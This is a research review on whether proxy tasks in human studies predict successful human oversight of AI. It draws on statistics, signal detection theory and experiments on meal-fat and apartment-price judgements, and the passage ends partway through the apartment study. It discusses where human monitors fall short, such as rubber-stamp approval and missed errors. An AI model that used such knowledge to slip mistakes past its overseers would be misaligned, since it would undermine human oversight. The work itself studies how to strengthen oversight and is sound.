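# Which proxy tasks in human studies predict successful oversight of AI

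## The four proxy tasks and the outcome they stand for

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. For example, a radiologist might correct an AI-drafted report, or a programmer might approve or refuse each command that a coding agent proposes. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching, filling in forms or paying.) The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override that output and halt the system.

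Designers try to help overseers by explaining the system's output and improving interfaces. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers usually give participants a proxy task, which is simpler than real oversight, and treat success on it as a sign that oversight would go well too. Four proxy tasks are common: predicting what the system will do, predicting how its output would change if the input changed, judging a plan before the system carries it out, and finding a mistake in finished work. Good results on any of them may not carry over to real decisions.

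### Why researchers use stand-ins

Real oversight is difficult to test directly. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe a test in which overseers would monitor a system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed faulty outputs, intervened when they should and overrode the right decisions. This requires people trained in running user studies, often takes several studies, and may need repeating whenever the system or the staff changes. Results from a hospital may also be a poor guide to oversight at a bank.

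Errors are also rare in any system good enough to deploy. If an agent gets one action in a hundred wrong, an overseer has to review about 1,000 actions to see ten mistakes. Ten is too few to measure the overseer's catch rate precisely. If they catch eight, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 44% to 97%. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of the permission requests they see, most of which are probably for safe, routine commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people who click "approve" all day stop looking closely at what they approve.

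Another difficulty is that nobody can work out from the 97% figure how many harmful commands got through, because that requires knowing which commands were harmful. A flight date is easy to check against a request, but fairness in hiring is harder to judge because, as Langer and colleagues point out, it has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once.

These problems mostly go away in a laboratory task. The experimenter plants the mistakes, so they know where the mistakes are and can make them frequent enough for the statistical analysis.

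### Three levels of evaluation

The standard vocabulary for this trade-off comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which sorts evaluations of explanations by how close they come to real use.

In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real task, or a shortened version if the full one would take too long. For instance, doctors might make diagnoses with and without an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard this as strong evidence because it directly tests what the system is for. As a demanding baseline, they recommend measuring how much explanations written by other humans help with the same task.

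Human-grounded evaluation uses real people but gives them a simplified task. Lay participants can replace specialists, which lowers the cost and widens the pool of participants. The experimenter can also control conditions that they couldn't control in a hospital ward, such as exactly how long each person has to read the explanation.

Functionally grounded evaluation uses no participants. The researcher picks a formal property that supposedly makes a model or an explanation easy to understand, such as how few features it uses, and measures that. This makes most sense once studies with people have shown that the property matters. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a survey of user studies by Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), notes that the two levels with human participants cost more.

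Doshi-Velez and Kim placed prediction tasks at the human-grounded level. Judging plans and finding errors can belong to either of the levels that involve people. A student who looks for a planted mistake in a made-up medical record is doing a human-grounded task, while a radiologist who looks for real mistakes in the reports of a deployed system is close to doing the real job. To link the levels, researchers need to know which features a simplified task must keep to preserve the essence of the real one, and in 2017 this was an open problem.

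### One booking, four tasks

The same example can illustrate all four tasks. A traveller asks an agent to book a morning flight from London to Amsterdam for tomorrow, and a flight back tomorrow night. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) used a similar request in a simulated booking environment, but the details that follow are invented. The agent finds a cheap outbound flight at 06:40 and a more expensive one at 08:15, and books the 06:40. For the return, it mistakenly picks a flight one night too late.

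In many experiments participants also see an explanation, and two kinds matter most. One is a feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input counted for or against the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a model that predicts flu. The display marks "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. For the booking agent, a feature attribution might be a bar chart with a long bar for price and a short one for departure time.

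A self-explanation is a language model's written account of why it gave an answer, for example "I chose the 06:40 because it was the cheapest morning flight." Such accounts tend to be plausible, meaning they sound convincing to people. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the answer.

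**Forward simulation** is the task of predicting the model's output for a given input. The participant sees the traveller's request and the list of available flights, and names the ones that the agent will book. The experimenter compares this prediction with what the agent booked, so if the agent booked the wrong return date, only a participant who predicted that mistake is marked correct. The task measures simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's outputs in general.

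This kind of scoring can mislead in two ways. If the agent is nearly always right, participants can score well by working out the correct booking and ignoring the agent, so the test needs a balance of cases where the agent is right and cases where it is wrong. An explanation can also give the answer away, as "I chose the 06:40" does. Hase and Bansal (2020) designed the tests in *Evaluating Explainable AI* to avoid both problems. They explained one set of cases and tested people on another, and they measured each person's accuracy before and after the explanations, crediting the explanations only with the change.

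**Counterfactual prediction** starts from a case whose outcome the participant already knows. The participant sees the request, the 06:40 booking and perhaps the agent's self-explanation, and then predicts which flight the agent will book for the same request if the 08:15 flight is now the cheaper one. The experimenter runs the agent on the changed version and checks the prediction against the result. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed a harder task, in which participants say what would have to change for the model to produce a different output. Hase and Bansal instead gave participants the change and asked them to predict the output, which is easier to run on many people and cases.

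A prediction again counts as correct if it matches the model's behaviour. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader should infer that the model would also answer "yes" for penguins. If it does, the prediction is correct, even though penguins can't fly. The scoring leaves out changed inputs that the explanation doesn't cover. For example, a remark about cheap flights doesn't help anyone predict the choice of hotel.

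A raw score on this task mixes what the explanation added with what people could have guessed anyway. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who use language models as the predictors, therefore collect each prediction twice, without the explanation and then with it. They divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

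If an explanation raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, the gain is 0.10 out of a possible 0.40, so the score is 0.25. A negative score means that the explanation made predictions less accurate. The formula doesn't depend on who makes the predictions, so it also works for human participants.

In **plan validation**, the participant reads a plan or specification before the agent acts and decides whether carrying it out will lead to acceptable behaviour. The booking agent might list four steps: search for morning flights to Amsterdam tomorrow, book one, search for return flights, book one. A careful reader should object that the third step omits "tomorrow night".

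He and colleagues asked participants to answer yes or no to whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. An expert had rated each plan from 1 to 5, and "yes" was the right answer only for a plan rated 5, which covered every requirement and every necessary detail. The flight plan above would earn a 4, because it covers the whole request but omits a detail that one of the actions needs, so a participant who trusted it would be wrong. The right answer depends on the quality of the written plan. An agent can still carry out a good plan badly, and the researchers asked about trust in the execution separately.

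**Error detection** is the task of finding mistakes in an AI's answer or in the record of its actions. Our participant now sees everything the agent did and says whether anything is wrong. Some experiments also require the participant to point to the mistake, because a person who distrusts every booking will flag the bad one too, perhaps complaining about the early start without mentioning the date. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which uses AI models as overseers, separately records whether an overseer that rejects a faulty recommendation names the requirement that the recommendation broke.

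Of the four tasks, this one looks most like oversight, but it usually differs from real oversight because participants know they are looking for mistakes, the mistakes are common, and missing one has no real consequences.

### Measuring the outcome itself

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when its risks require it. They judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Oversight needs both monitoring and intervention. An employee who notices the wrong return date but has no authority to cancel the ticket prevents no harm. In its most demanding form, oversight means intervening on bad outputs while trusting good ones.

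From here on, "oversight outcome" means how well people stop an AI's wrong outputs or actions while letting correct ones through, in an acceptable amount of time. Most of it is measured by the hit rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that a person rejects, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the person rejects. The base rate is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, so it describes the situation rather than the person.

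Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is a poor substitute. For example, the booking agent might take 100 actions, 10 of them bad, and three people could approve or stop each one.

| Overseer | Bad actions stopped (of 10) | Good actions stopped (of 90) | Accuracy | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful checker | 8 | 18 | 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Blanket approver | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
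| Reluctant checker | 5 | 4 | 91% | 0.5 | 0.04 |

The blanket approver provides no protection, yet its accuracy is ten points higher than the careful checker's because only 10 of the 100 actions are bad. Accuracy is an average of the hit rate and the share of good actions let through, weighted by how common bad and good actions are, so here the share of good actions let through counts nine times as much. If half the actions were bad, as they might well be in an experiment, the careful checker would still be 80% accurate, but the blanket approver would fall to 50%. The two are equally accurate when the base rate of bad actions is 20%. An experimenter can therefore reverse the ranking of two overseers by changing only the base rate.

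The careful checker prevents eight bad actions that blanket approval would let through, but also makes 18 needless stops. Leaving aside the time spent on reading, the extra work is worthwhile if a bad action does more than 2.25 times the damage of a needless stop, as a ticket for the wrong night easily does. If only 1% of actions were bad, the same hit and false alarm rates would produce about 25 needless stops for every justified one, and few people would put up with that for long.

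*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to oversight. This framework from psychology separates sensitivity (how well someone tells errors from correct work) from response bias (how readily they report an error given the evidence they see). The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The careful checker and the reluctant checker both have a d′ of about 1.7, so they are equally good at telling bad bookings from good ones, but the reluctant checker wants more evidence before stopping a booking. An explanation that only makes people more suspicious will raise both hits and false alarms without changing sensitivity.

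Much of the literature uses the term overreliance for accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Its rate is one minus the hit rate, which gives 20% for the careful checker and 100% for the blanket approver. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses under-reliance for the opposite error, rejecting correct output, which corresponds to the false alarm rate. Neither rate shows why people accepted an output. Someone who would have chosen the same wrong flight unaided has agreed with the agent without relying on it, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cautions that the common accept-or-reject measures cannot distinguish agreement from reliance. One way to separate them is to have people decide before seeing the AI's advice.

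The original papers don't all use "hit" and "false alarm" as this report does, so readers should also check each paper's definitions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm, but only where the person had first disagreed with the AI. In that paper, a high false alarm rate therefore means too much trust in the AI, whereas in this report it means too little.

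## Theory: when one task can stand in for another

A claim that a proxy task "predicts" good oversight can mean three things. It can mean that people who do well on forward simulation also catch more of the AI's mistakes. It can mean that if one explanation design beats another on forward simulation, it also beats it when people oversee the system. Or it can mean that a link found in one setting, such as students checking invented flight bookings, also holds in another, such as radiologists checking real reports.

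Which claim is needed depends on the purpose. A hospital that used a short prediction test to pick its best overseers would rely on the claim about people. A company choosing between two interfaces needs the claim about designs, and so does a researcher who wants to show that an explanation helps. Anyone who applies a laboratory result to a workplace needs the claim about settings as well.

Evidence about people is easily mistaken for evidence about designs. Conscientious participants probably do well on most tasks, so prediction and oversight scores can correlate across people even if no explanation improves oversight. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes software that Meta uses to vet proxy measures. The software separately checks whether a proxy tracks the real outcome for individual units, whether it leads to the same overall estimate, and whether the relationship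 is stable across domains. In two of the six applications the paper details, these checks ruled out every candidate proxy.

### The standard from clinical trials

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades. A cancer trial may need many years to show whether a drug prolongs life, so researchers often measure something that happens sooner, such as whether the tumour shrinks. They call the stand-in a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set a strict standard for it. If T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the true outcome, the central condition is, in simplified form:

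P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

Once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve our forecast of the outcome. The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome, and its changes must not cancel out on average. Under these conditions, a valid test for a treatment effect on the surrogate is also a valid test for an effect on the outcome.

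Tumour shrinkage fails the standard if one of the drugs is toxic enough to kill patients, because those deaths don't result from the drug's effect on the tumour. Whether a surrogate meets the standard also depends on which treatments are being compared. In Prentice's example, blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs but is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol.

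For explanations, T is whether people see the explanation, S is their score on the proxy task, and Y is how well they oversee the system. The standard requires that the explanation affect oversight only through whatever the proxy measures. As an example with invented numbers, suppose we sort participants into good and poor predictors of the model and record the share of wrong outputs each group stops.

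| Condition | Share who predict well | Hit rate, good predictors | Hit rate, poor predictors | Hit rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40% | 70% | 50% | 58% |
| Explanation that meets the standard | 80% | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| Explanation that also makes people more trusting | 80% | 60% | 40% | 56% |

Both explanations double the share of good predictors, and good predictors catch more mistakes in every row. But the second explanation lowers the overall hit rate because it makes everyone more likely to accept the AI's output. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, yet still does harm. Persuasive wording is one plausible way for an explanation to affect oversight other than through the proxy. Attention is another, since people may study an explanation closely when they have to predict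 the model and skim it when they only have to decide.

Medical trials show that the claim about people can hold when the claim about designs has little support. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses an analysis of 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients who had drug treatment before surgery. Patients with no detectable tumour left after the drugs had less than half the other patients' rate of later relapses and other adverse events (hazard ratio 0.44). Across the trials, however, a drug's effect on the share of such patients explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events (R² = 0.03, 95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25). One likely reason is that low-risk patients tend to do well on both measures whatever drug they take, much as conscientious participants tend to do well on both the proxy and the real task whatever design they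 use.

Surrogates sometimes work. In eight trials of another breast cancer treatment, the effect on survival without relapse explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival. But a surrogate that works in one period may become less reliable later. For advanced colorectal cancer, Buyse and colleagues report an R² of 0.98 across ten trials from a time when patients had few options after a first drug failed, and 0.46 in a later analysis of 22 trials. The newer treatments that patients could receive after the surrogate was measured may have weakened the link. An oversight proxy could become less predictive in a similar way if, for example, a new model made subtler mistakes.

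Meeting Prentice's condition in each trial doesn't guarantee that the surrogate will rank treatments correctly across trials. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) proves that the two properties are logically independent. For example, explanations might affect oversight only through prediction skill, but that skill might help with some explanations and make people complacent with others. Every experiment would then meet the condition, yet the gain in prediction wouldn't show whether oversight will improve. Conversely, each explanation might raise prediction and oversight by equal amounts through separate routes. That would break Prentice's condition, but a designer could still forecast the gain in oversight from the gain in prediction.

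For choosing designs, the most direct evidence comes from many experiments that measure gains on both the proxy task and oversight itself. Health agencies take much the same view of surrogate outcomes in medicine. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe three levels of evidence for a surrogate, from biological plausibility, the weakest, to an association across patients, to an association between treatment effects across many randomised trials. The argument that people who understand a model should oversee it better belongs at the weakest level, with biological plausibility. Weir and Taylor also cite a comparison of 185 trials in which 62% of those using surrogates reported a positive effect, against 37% of those using final outcomes. Researchers who rely on proxy tasks should probably expect their results to look somewhat too favourable as well.

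### Predicting a model and judging it

Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions and gets 20 wrong. Ana can predict all 100 outputs but can't tell which are wrong. She has no reason to reject any particular answer, so she accepts them all and catches no mistakes. If she rejected 20 at random, she would catch four mistakes and block 16 correct answers on average. Ben predicts only 60 of the outputs but recognises and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Ana scores 40 points higher than Ben on forward simulation, but her hit rate in oversight is 0 and his is 0.75.

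Ben could plausibly get his scores by answering each question himself, predicting that the model will give the same answer, and later rejecting any output that differs from his own. Suppose he and the model give the same answer to 60 questions, 55 correctly and five incorrectly. He rejects the other 40 outputs, of which 15 are wrong and 25 are correct. His false alarm rate is 0.31, and his checking helps only if a missed mistake does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a needless rejection. Forward simulation also gives him zero on the 15 questions that he gets right and the model gets wrong, although knowing those answers is what lets him catch the model's mistakes.

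Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, formally distinguish predicting a model's answer from recognizing its errors. Let f(x) be the correct answer for input x and g(x) the model's answer. The model is wrong wherever f(x) ≠ g(x). Forward simulation tests knowledge of g, whereas an overseer needs to know where f and g differ. The overseer can usually see g(x), so they don't need to predict it.

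Chen and colleagues prove that an explanation derived only from the model can help people predict an output they can't see. They also prove that when people can see the output, such an explanation can't help them spot errors unless they know something about the task. Their example is an alien who understands no human language and has to sort texts by topic. When the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this string of symbols with the sports category, but can't judge whether the link makes sense. A human reader can judge that, just as someone who sees that a model used a defendant's race to predict reoffending has grounds to doubt the prediction. Both results cover ideal reasoning about single cases, and they don't apply to explanations that add outside information, such as how often the model has been wrong on similar inputs.

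The best argument for the proxy starts from the same definitions. A person who knows f and can predict g can work out where the model will fail before it runs. When there are only two possible answers, anyone who knows the right answer and whether the model will miss it also knows the model's output. Forecasting failures therefore requires some ability to predict the model. Chen and colleagues point out that developers debugging a model generally know the right answers and need to learn what the model does. An overseer with time to check only a tenth of an agent's actions also benefits from knowing in advance where the agent tends to go wrong.

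So forward simulation makes most sense as a proxy when people already know the task well and must decide where to look or what to delegate. It makes much less sense when they can already see the output and the hard part is knowing the right answer. Even people who predict a model's outputs well may understand the model poorly. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 participants use the regions that a simulated AI highlighted on charts to predict how it would classify the charts. Some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Their predictions might fail on new kinds of charts.

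### What an explanation is worth for a decision

The surrogate standard tests whether a proxy result carries over to oversight, but it doesn't measure how much an explanation could have helped. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) addresses this question by treating an explanation as information for a decision.

They first describe the task as a decision problem, with a set of actions, an unknown state, a score for each combination of action and state, and the probability of each state. When a person oversees the booking agent, the actions are to approve a booking or stop it, and the unknown state is whether the booking is bad. Suppose the person loses 5 points for approving a bad booking and 1 point for stopping a good one. As before, 10 of 100 bookings are bad.

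The next step is to imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each piece of information goes with each state, and always takes the action with the best expected score. Given information V, this person's average score is:

R(V) = average over v of [max over actions a of E(score of a | V = v)]

With no information about individual cases, the ideal decision-maker has to treat every booking alike, and the formula reduces to:

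R(∅) = max over actions a of E(score of a)

Approving all 100 bookings costs 50 points and stopping them all costs 90, so R(∅) is −0.50 per booking.

Let X be everything the overseer can see about a case. Guo and colleagues define the theoretic value of explanation as R(X) − R(∅). If the full record would let an ideal reader stop all ten bad bookings with only five needless stops, R(X) is −0.05 and the theoretic value is 0.45. No overseer who works from this record can do better than R(X) on average, whatever explanation they receive.

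The formula doesn't depend on any particular explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the input and output adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who can already see both. Explanations help real people because they overlook things, such as a wrong date in a long log. The theoretic value measures how much useful information there is to find. In an example built from hospital records, where the decision is whether to perform a biopsy, this value was about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the score available without looking at individual patients.

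People find some of this information unaided. The second quantity, the potential human-complementary value, is R(X) − R(A), where A stands for the decisions that people make without the explanation. The careful checker from the booking example stopped eight of the ten bad bookings and 18 of the 90 good ones, and so lost 10 + 18 = 28 points. R(A) is therefore −0.28, and an explanation could add up to 0.23. Plain accuracy favours approving every booking here, so under that measure the checker's warnings would have no value to an ideal decision-maker.

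The third quantity is the behavioural value, the measured effect on real people:

behavioural value = B(with explanation) − B(without explanation)

B is people's average score. If the checker, given the explanation, stopped nine bad bookings and made 14 needless stops, the loss would fall to 19 points. The behavioural value would be 0.09, about 40% of the 0.23 available.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random words carry no information about how the AI works, so much of the benefit may have come from something other than understanding the AI, such as greater willingness to follow its advice. Forward simulation could easily miss such an effect. In the other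 experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and the explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Most of these explanations added almost no information to people's own judgments, so there was little reason to expect a gain. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman recommends checking the theoretic and complementary values before testing an explanation on people. If both are small, a disappointing result is weak evidence against the explanation.

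Each proxy task is a decision problem too, and most differ from oversight in what the participant is trying to find out.

| Task | What the participant has to work out | Main difference from oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | The model's output | An overseer can usually see the output |
| Counterfactual prediction | The output for a changed input | The overseer has to decide about the original case |
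| Plan validation | Whether the plan will lead to acceptable behaviour | The agent can still carry out a good plan badly |
| Error detection | Whether the work contains a mistake | Mistakes are usually more common, and the costs differ |

An explanation that helps with one decision may be useless for another. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, an ideal participant can predict that output perfectly from the input, so forward simulation offers the largest possible R(X). But the same input may reveal almost nothing about whether the output is correct. Error detection has the strongest theoretical case as a proxy for oversight because both tasks require judging whether the output is wrong. One display is more informative than another about this if it serves an ideal decision-maker at least as well under every scoring rule. The more informative display therefore keeps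 its advantage when the penalties for mistakes change, although real people may still use it badly.

Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline separate four ways in which people fall short of the ideal. People may start with the wrong idea of how common each state is, misread the display, draw the wrong conclusion from what they read, or choose the wrong action given what they believe. Forward simulation hardly tests the choice of action, because a wrong guess has no consequences for participants to weigh. An error detection task in which half the answers are wrong may teach participants to expect far more mistakes than a deployed system makes. Many studies also leave out facts that participants need to make the best decision. Hullman and her co-authors judged that only six of 35 studies that claimed to find flawed behaviour in AI-assisted decisions supplied enough information to support the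 claim.

### How little a few designs can prove

Testing whether a proxy task ranks designs correctly requires comparing designs, and most experiments include only a few. An experiment with two explanations gives one comparison, and even if the tasks were unrelated, the explanation that does better on the proxy task would also do better in oversight half the time. Recruiting 10,000 participants would settle which explanation is better on each task, but it would still give only one comparison. If the ranking reverses between tasks, that is more informative than a match because it proves that the proxy can fail, though not how often.

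With only five designs, even close agreement between two tasks can fall short of statistical significance. If the tasks rank the designs identically except that two neighbours swap places, the rank correlation is 0.9. Of the 120 possible orderings of five designs, one matches the proxy ranking exactly and four differ by a single swap of neighbours, so chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.9 in 5 of 120 cases. Counting equally strong negative correlations doubles this to 10 of 120, a two-sided p-value of about 0.08, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Perfect agreement would give a p-value of about 0.02 with five designs, but about 0.08 with four.

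Ruling out chance is also a weak standard. Weir and Taylor report that Germany's health technology agency counts a surrogate as highly reliable only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is at least 0.85. By the standard approximation for an ordinary correlation, an observed correlation of 0.95 would meet this rule with about 15 designs, while 0.9 would need about 86.

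Measurement error can also hide a real link. In a worked example by Schultzberg, the true effects on the proxy explain 60% of the variation in the true effects on the outcome, but ordinary sampling noise reduces the observed figure to 24%. Larger samples in each experiment help, but they can't create a link where there is none. Schultzberg also analysed 183 interventions from an archive of experiments by the media company Upworthy. The effects on the proxy and the outcome were both measured precisely, but the relationship between them was still weak. Under a decision rule based on that relationship, all 183 interventions still needed a direct test of the outcome.

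## Experiments that measured a proxy task and real decisions together

The most direct way to test a proxy task is to try the same explanations in the proxy task and in real decisions, and check whether the same one performs best in both. Few researchers have done this, and most of the evidence comes from two projects, one about the fat content of meals and the other about apartment prices. Both provide evidence on whether a proxy task picks the right design, but not on whether it picks good overseers or carries over to new settings. The decisions were "real" only in that participants made the judgement the AI was meant to support. Participants were online workers who earned a few dollars, and their decisions didn't affect any actual meals or apartment purchases.

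### Judging the fat content of meals

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated AI that decided from a photo whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate. The AI was right on 75% of the plates. The researchers explained its decisions in two ways. One explanation showed photos of four other plates that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

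The proxy-task results come from 183 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person saw 24 plates, 12 explained with examples and 12 with ingredient lists. In this task, called forward simulation, participants saw the explanation and the plate's true fat content and had to predict the AI's hidden verdict.

In a separate experiment, 102 other people saw the same plates and answered the fat question themselves. Eighteen worked alone, 19 saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, and 65 saw the verdict with an explanation, again 12 plates of each kind. The question had only two answers, so anyone who answered correctly when the AI was wrong had rejected its verdict. Accuracy on the plates the AI got wrong is therefore the hit rate.

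| Measure | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: verdicts predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: same, when the explanation was faulty | 40% | 41% |
| Decisions: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decisions: correct when the AI was wrong (hit rate) | 63% | 48% |
| Proxy task: average trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Decisions: average trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
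| Proxy task: share preferring this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Decisions: share preferring this AI | 37% | 63% |

The two kinds of explanation, examples and ingredient lists, tied on both the proxy task and overall decision accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, people shown examples were right 63% of the time, compared with 48% for people shown ingredient lists. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 26 percentage points for this difference, so the true difference may be large or quite small.

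The difference barely showed in overall accuracy because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the plates. A 15-point gain on those plates adds less than four points to the total, and people with examples lost about two of those points by doing slightly worse when the AI was right. Their false alarm rate was 22%, compared with 19% for people with ingredient lists. These averages give a d′ of about 1.1 for examples and 0.8 for lists, so the examples seem to have helped people tell good verdicts from bad ones, rather than simply making them more suspicious.

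People who worked alone got only 46% of the plates right, no better than guessing. People who knew so little about fat could still catch most of the AI's mistakes, probably because many of the mistakes were visible. In one case the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the example photos made the error easy to see. Spotting it took some knowledge of food but none of fat percentages. People could also spot mistakes from ingredient lists, as when the AI mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon, but they had to compare each word with the photo.

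Trust and preference ratings reversed between the two experiments. People who predicted the AI's verdicts trusted it more when it showed examples, and 62% preferred that version. People who made decisions trusted it more when it showed ingredient lists, and 63% preferred those, even though the lists made them worse at catching mistakes.

### How far the meal experiments support their conclusion

Buçinca and colleagues write in their abstract that "evaluations with proxy tasks did not predict the results" of evaluations with actual decisions. For accuracy, this is true only in the narrow sense that the proxy task missed a difference between the explanations. It didn't favour the worse one. A designer who relied on it would have judged the explanations equally good. If the designer had then chosen the version that the proxy participants preferred, they would have chosen examples, which turned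 out to be better for catching mistakes. The ratings reversed between the proxy task and the actual decisions, but the researchers describe the contrast in performance as "less pronounced".

Chance probably doesn't explain the mismatch, though it could. Buçinca and colleagues analysed each experiment separately, and a significant result in one and a null result in the other don't prove that the two differ. Examples led by 15 points in decisions when the AI was wrong and trailed by one point in predictions when the explanation was faulty, a gap of 16 points. If individual scores varied as much in the proxy experiment as in the decision experiment, this gap is about 2.4 standard errors. The researchers also repeated both experiments with an almost identical setup and report the same pattern of significant results, but they give no figures for the repeats.

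The cause of the mismatch is harder to establish, because the experiments differed in more than the task. Each used different participants, and the decision-makers earned $5 while the proxy participants earned $2. Proxy participants knew the true fat content, while decision-makers had to judge it. The explanations also differed slightly, because those in the decision experiment included the AI's verdict.

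The proxy task may have been a poor test of prediction. The screen displayed the true fat content and the AI was right on 75% of the plates, so a participant who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have scored 75%, but the average participant scored 64%. The study also had no group that made predictions without an explanation, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation helped people predict the AI. Hase and Bansal's version of forward simulation, which avoids both problems, might have found a difference between the two kinds of explanation or shown that neither taught people anything.

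In the decision experiment, people who saw explanations got 74% of the plates right, compared with 68% for those who saw only the verdict. The proxy experiment couldn't have predicted this gain because it compared one explanation with another. It therefore offers no evidence on whether an explanation is better than none, a question many researchers use proxy tasks to answer.

The project had only two designs, too few to show how often a proxy task misses a real difference. No participant did both tasks, so the data don't show whether people who predict the AI well also catch more of its mistakes.

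Later papers sometimes treat the result as conclusive. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) write that results from proxy tasks "could not be used to predict" results from actual decisions, which draws a general rule about proxy tasks from one missed difference. Baer and colleagues are more careful, citing the same work to say that proxy results "do not necessarily translate" into better performance by people working with AI.

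Baer and colleagues also defend forward simulation as a minimum requirement. They argue that an explanation is unlikely to improve decisions in practice if it can't help people predict the AI in a controlled setting where background knowledge is no use. The meal experiments don't contradict this, because they didn't test whether the explanations improved prediction. But the requirement may be too strict, since even random highlights improved decisions in the hotel review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Baer and colleagues could reply that such gains come from persuasion and would disappear with a less accurate AI.

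### Pricing apartments with a visible model

The second project, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), is much larger, with 3,800 participants across four experiments. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the data. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a simple statistical model.

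The first experiment divided 1,250 participants into five groups. Four groups used a model with either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and saw either how the model worked or only the price it predicted. The fifth group had no model. Every participant saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers chose ordinary apartments on which the two models' rounded prices agreed. Differences between the four groups with a model therefore came from how the researchers presented it.

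Anyone who could see the workings of the two-input model could calculate its price by hand:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

After 10 practice apartments, participants worked through 12 more. For each one, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. Unlike participants in the meal experiments, each person therefore did the proxy task and made a decision about the same apartment.

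The last two apartments exposed a flaw in the model, which added $350,000 for every bathroom, even in apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model priced it at $1.19 million. The other was an invented 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at about $1.5 million. A careful overseer should have estimated much lower prices for both.

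People who could see the two-input model were much better at predicting its prices than the other groups (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001). This advantage in forward simulation did not lead them to make better use of the model on the ten ordinary apartments, where they followed its prices no more closely than people with the hidden eight-input model (p = 0.5). Following more closely would have helped, since participants who adjusted the model's prices made them less accurate on average.

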